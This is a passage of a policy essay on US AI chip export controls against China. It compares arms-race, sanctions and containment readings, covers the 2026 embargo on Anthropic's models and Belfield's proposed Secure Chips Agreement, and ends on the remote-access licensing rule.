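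A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that cutting off Europe was probably a side effect. Officials wanted to stop a model they thought unsafe, and export control was the only legal tool available. This explanation fits the facts better than a plan to hurt allies, since Americans lost the models too. But the effect on allies may be much the same. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the administration had been urging other countries to build on American AI, and the order gave them a reason not to.

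The June 2026 order has a precedent in the nuclear arms race. In 1946 Congress stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952. Containment depends on allies trusting the leading power to keep supplying them. An order like the one in June 2026 therefore harms a containment policy more than it harms a country's efforts in an arms race, where the country may be willing to rely on itself.

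The order ended much as the ZTE ban of 2018 had, once the company accepted conditions. It was coercion, but of an American firm.

### What kind of agreement each theory allows

Each theory leads to a different sort of bargain, because each gives the United States something different to offer.

| If the controls are | The United States offers | China offers | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an arms race | A limit on its own AI | The same limit | The 2026 promise to keep humans in military decisions |
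| Coercive sanctions | An end to a restriction | A change in behaviour | Design software for magnets, 2025 |
| Containment | Looser rules as the threat fades | Nothing in particular | CoCom's much shorter lists of 1990 and 1991 |

The promise about military decisions is the kind of mutual limit that arms race theory would lead us to expect, but it is weak. It restricts how the two armed forces use AI but not how much of it they build. The Washington Naval Treaty limited ships, which a rival could count, whereas neither government can easily see whether an officer or a program chose a target.

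In most of the bargains of 2025, each government eased some of its measures against the other in return for similar relief. Containment also allows for easing, but only after the rival has become less dangerous, and no American official argued that China had done so between April and July 2025. The Board of Trade fits containment better because its tariff cuts cover only goods that both governments regard as non-strategic.

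Economic warfare leaves the least room for agreement, because a government that wants to weaken its rival gains nothing from the rival's good behaviour. Such a government might still settle if China could do equal damage in return, and the truce of October 2025 is partly a settlement of that kind. A government mainly interested in preventing war would offer a reliable supply of chips up to a fixed level. The H200 ceiling could have worked that way if Washington had promised to keep it in place.

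### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed making the export controls the basis of a treaty. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import advanced chips only if it regulated its most powerful AI systems to an agreed standard. A new international agency would inspect each country's rules and certify them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

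The proposal combines elements of all three kinds of agreement. It uses denial as pressure, as coercive sanctions do, and limits every member, as arms control does. It could also last as long as containment, because a country that stopped complying would lose its supply. Unlike the present controls, it would specify what China had to do to get the chips.

The difficulty for Washington is that China might get certified. It could then buy as many chips as it could afford, and the American lead would depend on which country spent more. This would satisfy an American government that mainly feared dangerous AI, but not one that wanted the largest possible lead, as Sullivan did.

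China would still depend on the United States and its allies for the chips, whereas members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can at least mine their own uranium. It would have to accept inspections now in return for supplies that a hostile American president could find a pretext to stop. China also has less reason to join as Huawei's chips improve, so an offer that might tempt Beijing in 2027 could have little appeal by 2032.

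### Can a government trade denial away and keep it?

When the United States trades chips for magnets, it gives China goods that last longer than the ones it gets back. American carmakers use up their magnets within weeks, so China can threaten to cut off the supply again next year. An H200 works for years, so if China bought 600,000 of them during a short truce, it would still have the added compute when the United States had to bargain for magnets again.

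The prospect of a trade can also lead Chinese companies to put off switching to Huawei's chips. Suppose that a company can either spend 10 now to adapt its software to those chips or lose 4 in each year that it cannot buy Nvidia's. Over five years, a permanent embargo would cost it 20, so it adapts. If it expects to be cut off for only two of those years, it would lose 8, so it waits for Washington to relent. It adapts only if it expects to be cut off for more than half of the five years.

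A reliable promise of relief from export controls could slow China's search for substitutes, as Nvidia and Lutnick hoped. But Washington reversed itself on the H20 within three months, and Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 lasted only a few months. After both experiences, a Chinese manager would probably keep looking for substitutes even if he thought the next bargain was likely to succeed.

So far Washington has traded away relatively little of what matters most. It has kept the ban on Blackwell chips throughout, and the bargains of 2025 included neither EUV machines nor high-bandwidth memory. If the aim is economic warfare, the machines matter more than the chips. Officials may have decided to bargain with chips and withhold the machines, but their changes of mind over the H20 and the H200 seem to have come more from arguments within the administration than from a plan.

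Allied governments have to decide whether to believe in such a plan. A Dutch minister who saw Washington trade chip licences for magnets might expect it to bargain over ASML's machines next. Congress could reassure him by writing the main controls into law, but then the president could no longer offer to lift them, and any agreement like Belfield's would need the consent of Congress as well as Beijing.

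How the administration applies the remote-access rule may soon show which use of the controls it puts first. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before data centres with large Chinese customers need licences. Trump could offer generous licensing in Miami in return for a longer truce, and BIS could grant it through case-by-case review without changing the rule. Chinese developers would then keep access to most of the rented chips that the rule put at risk.
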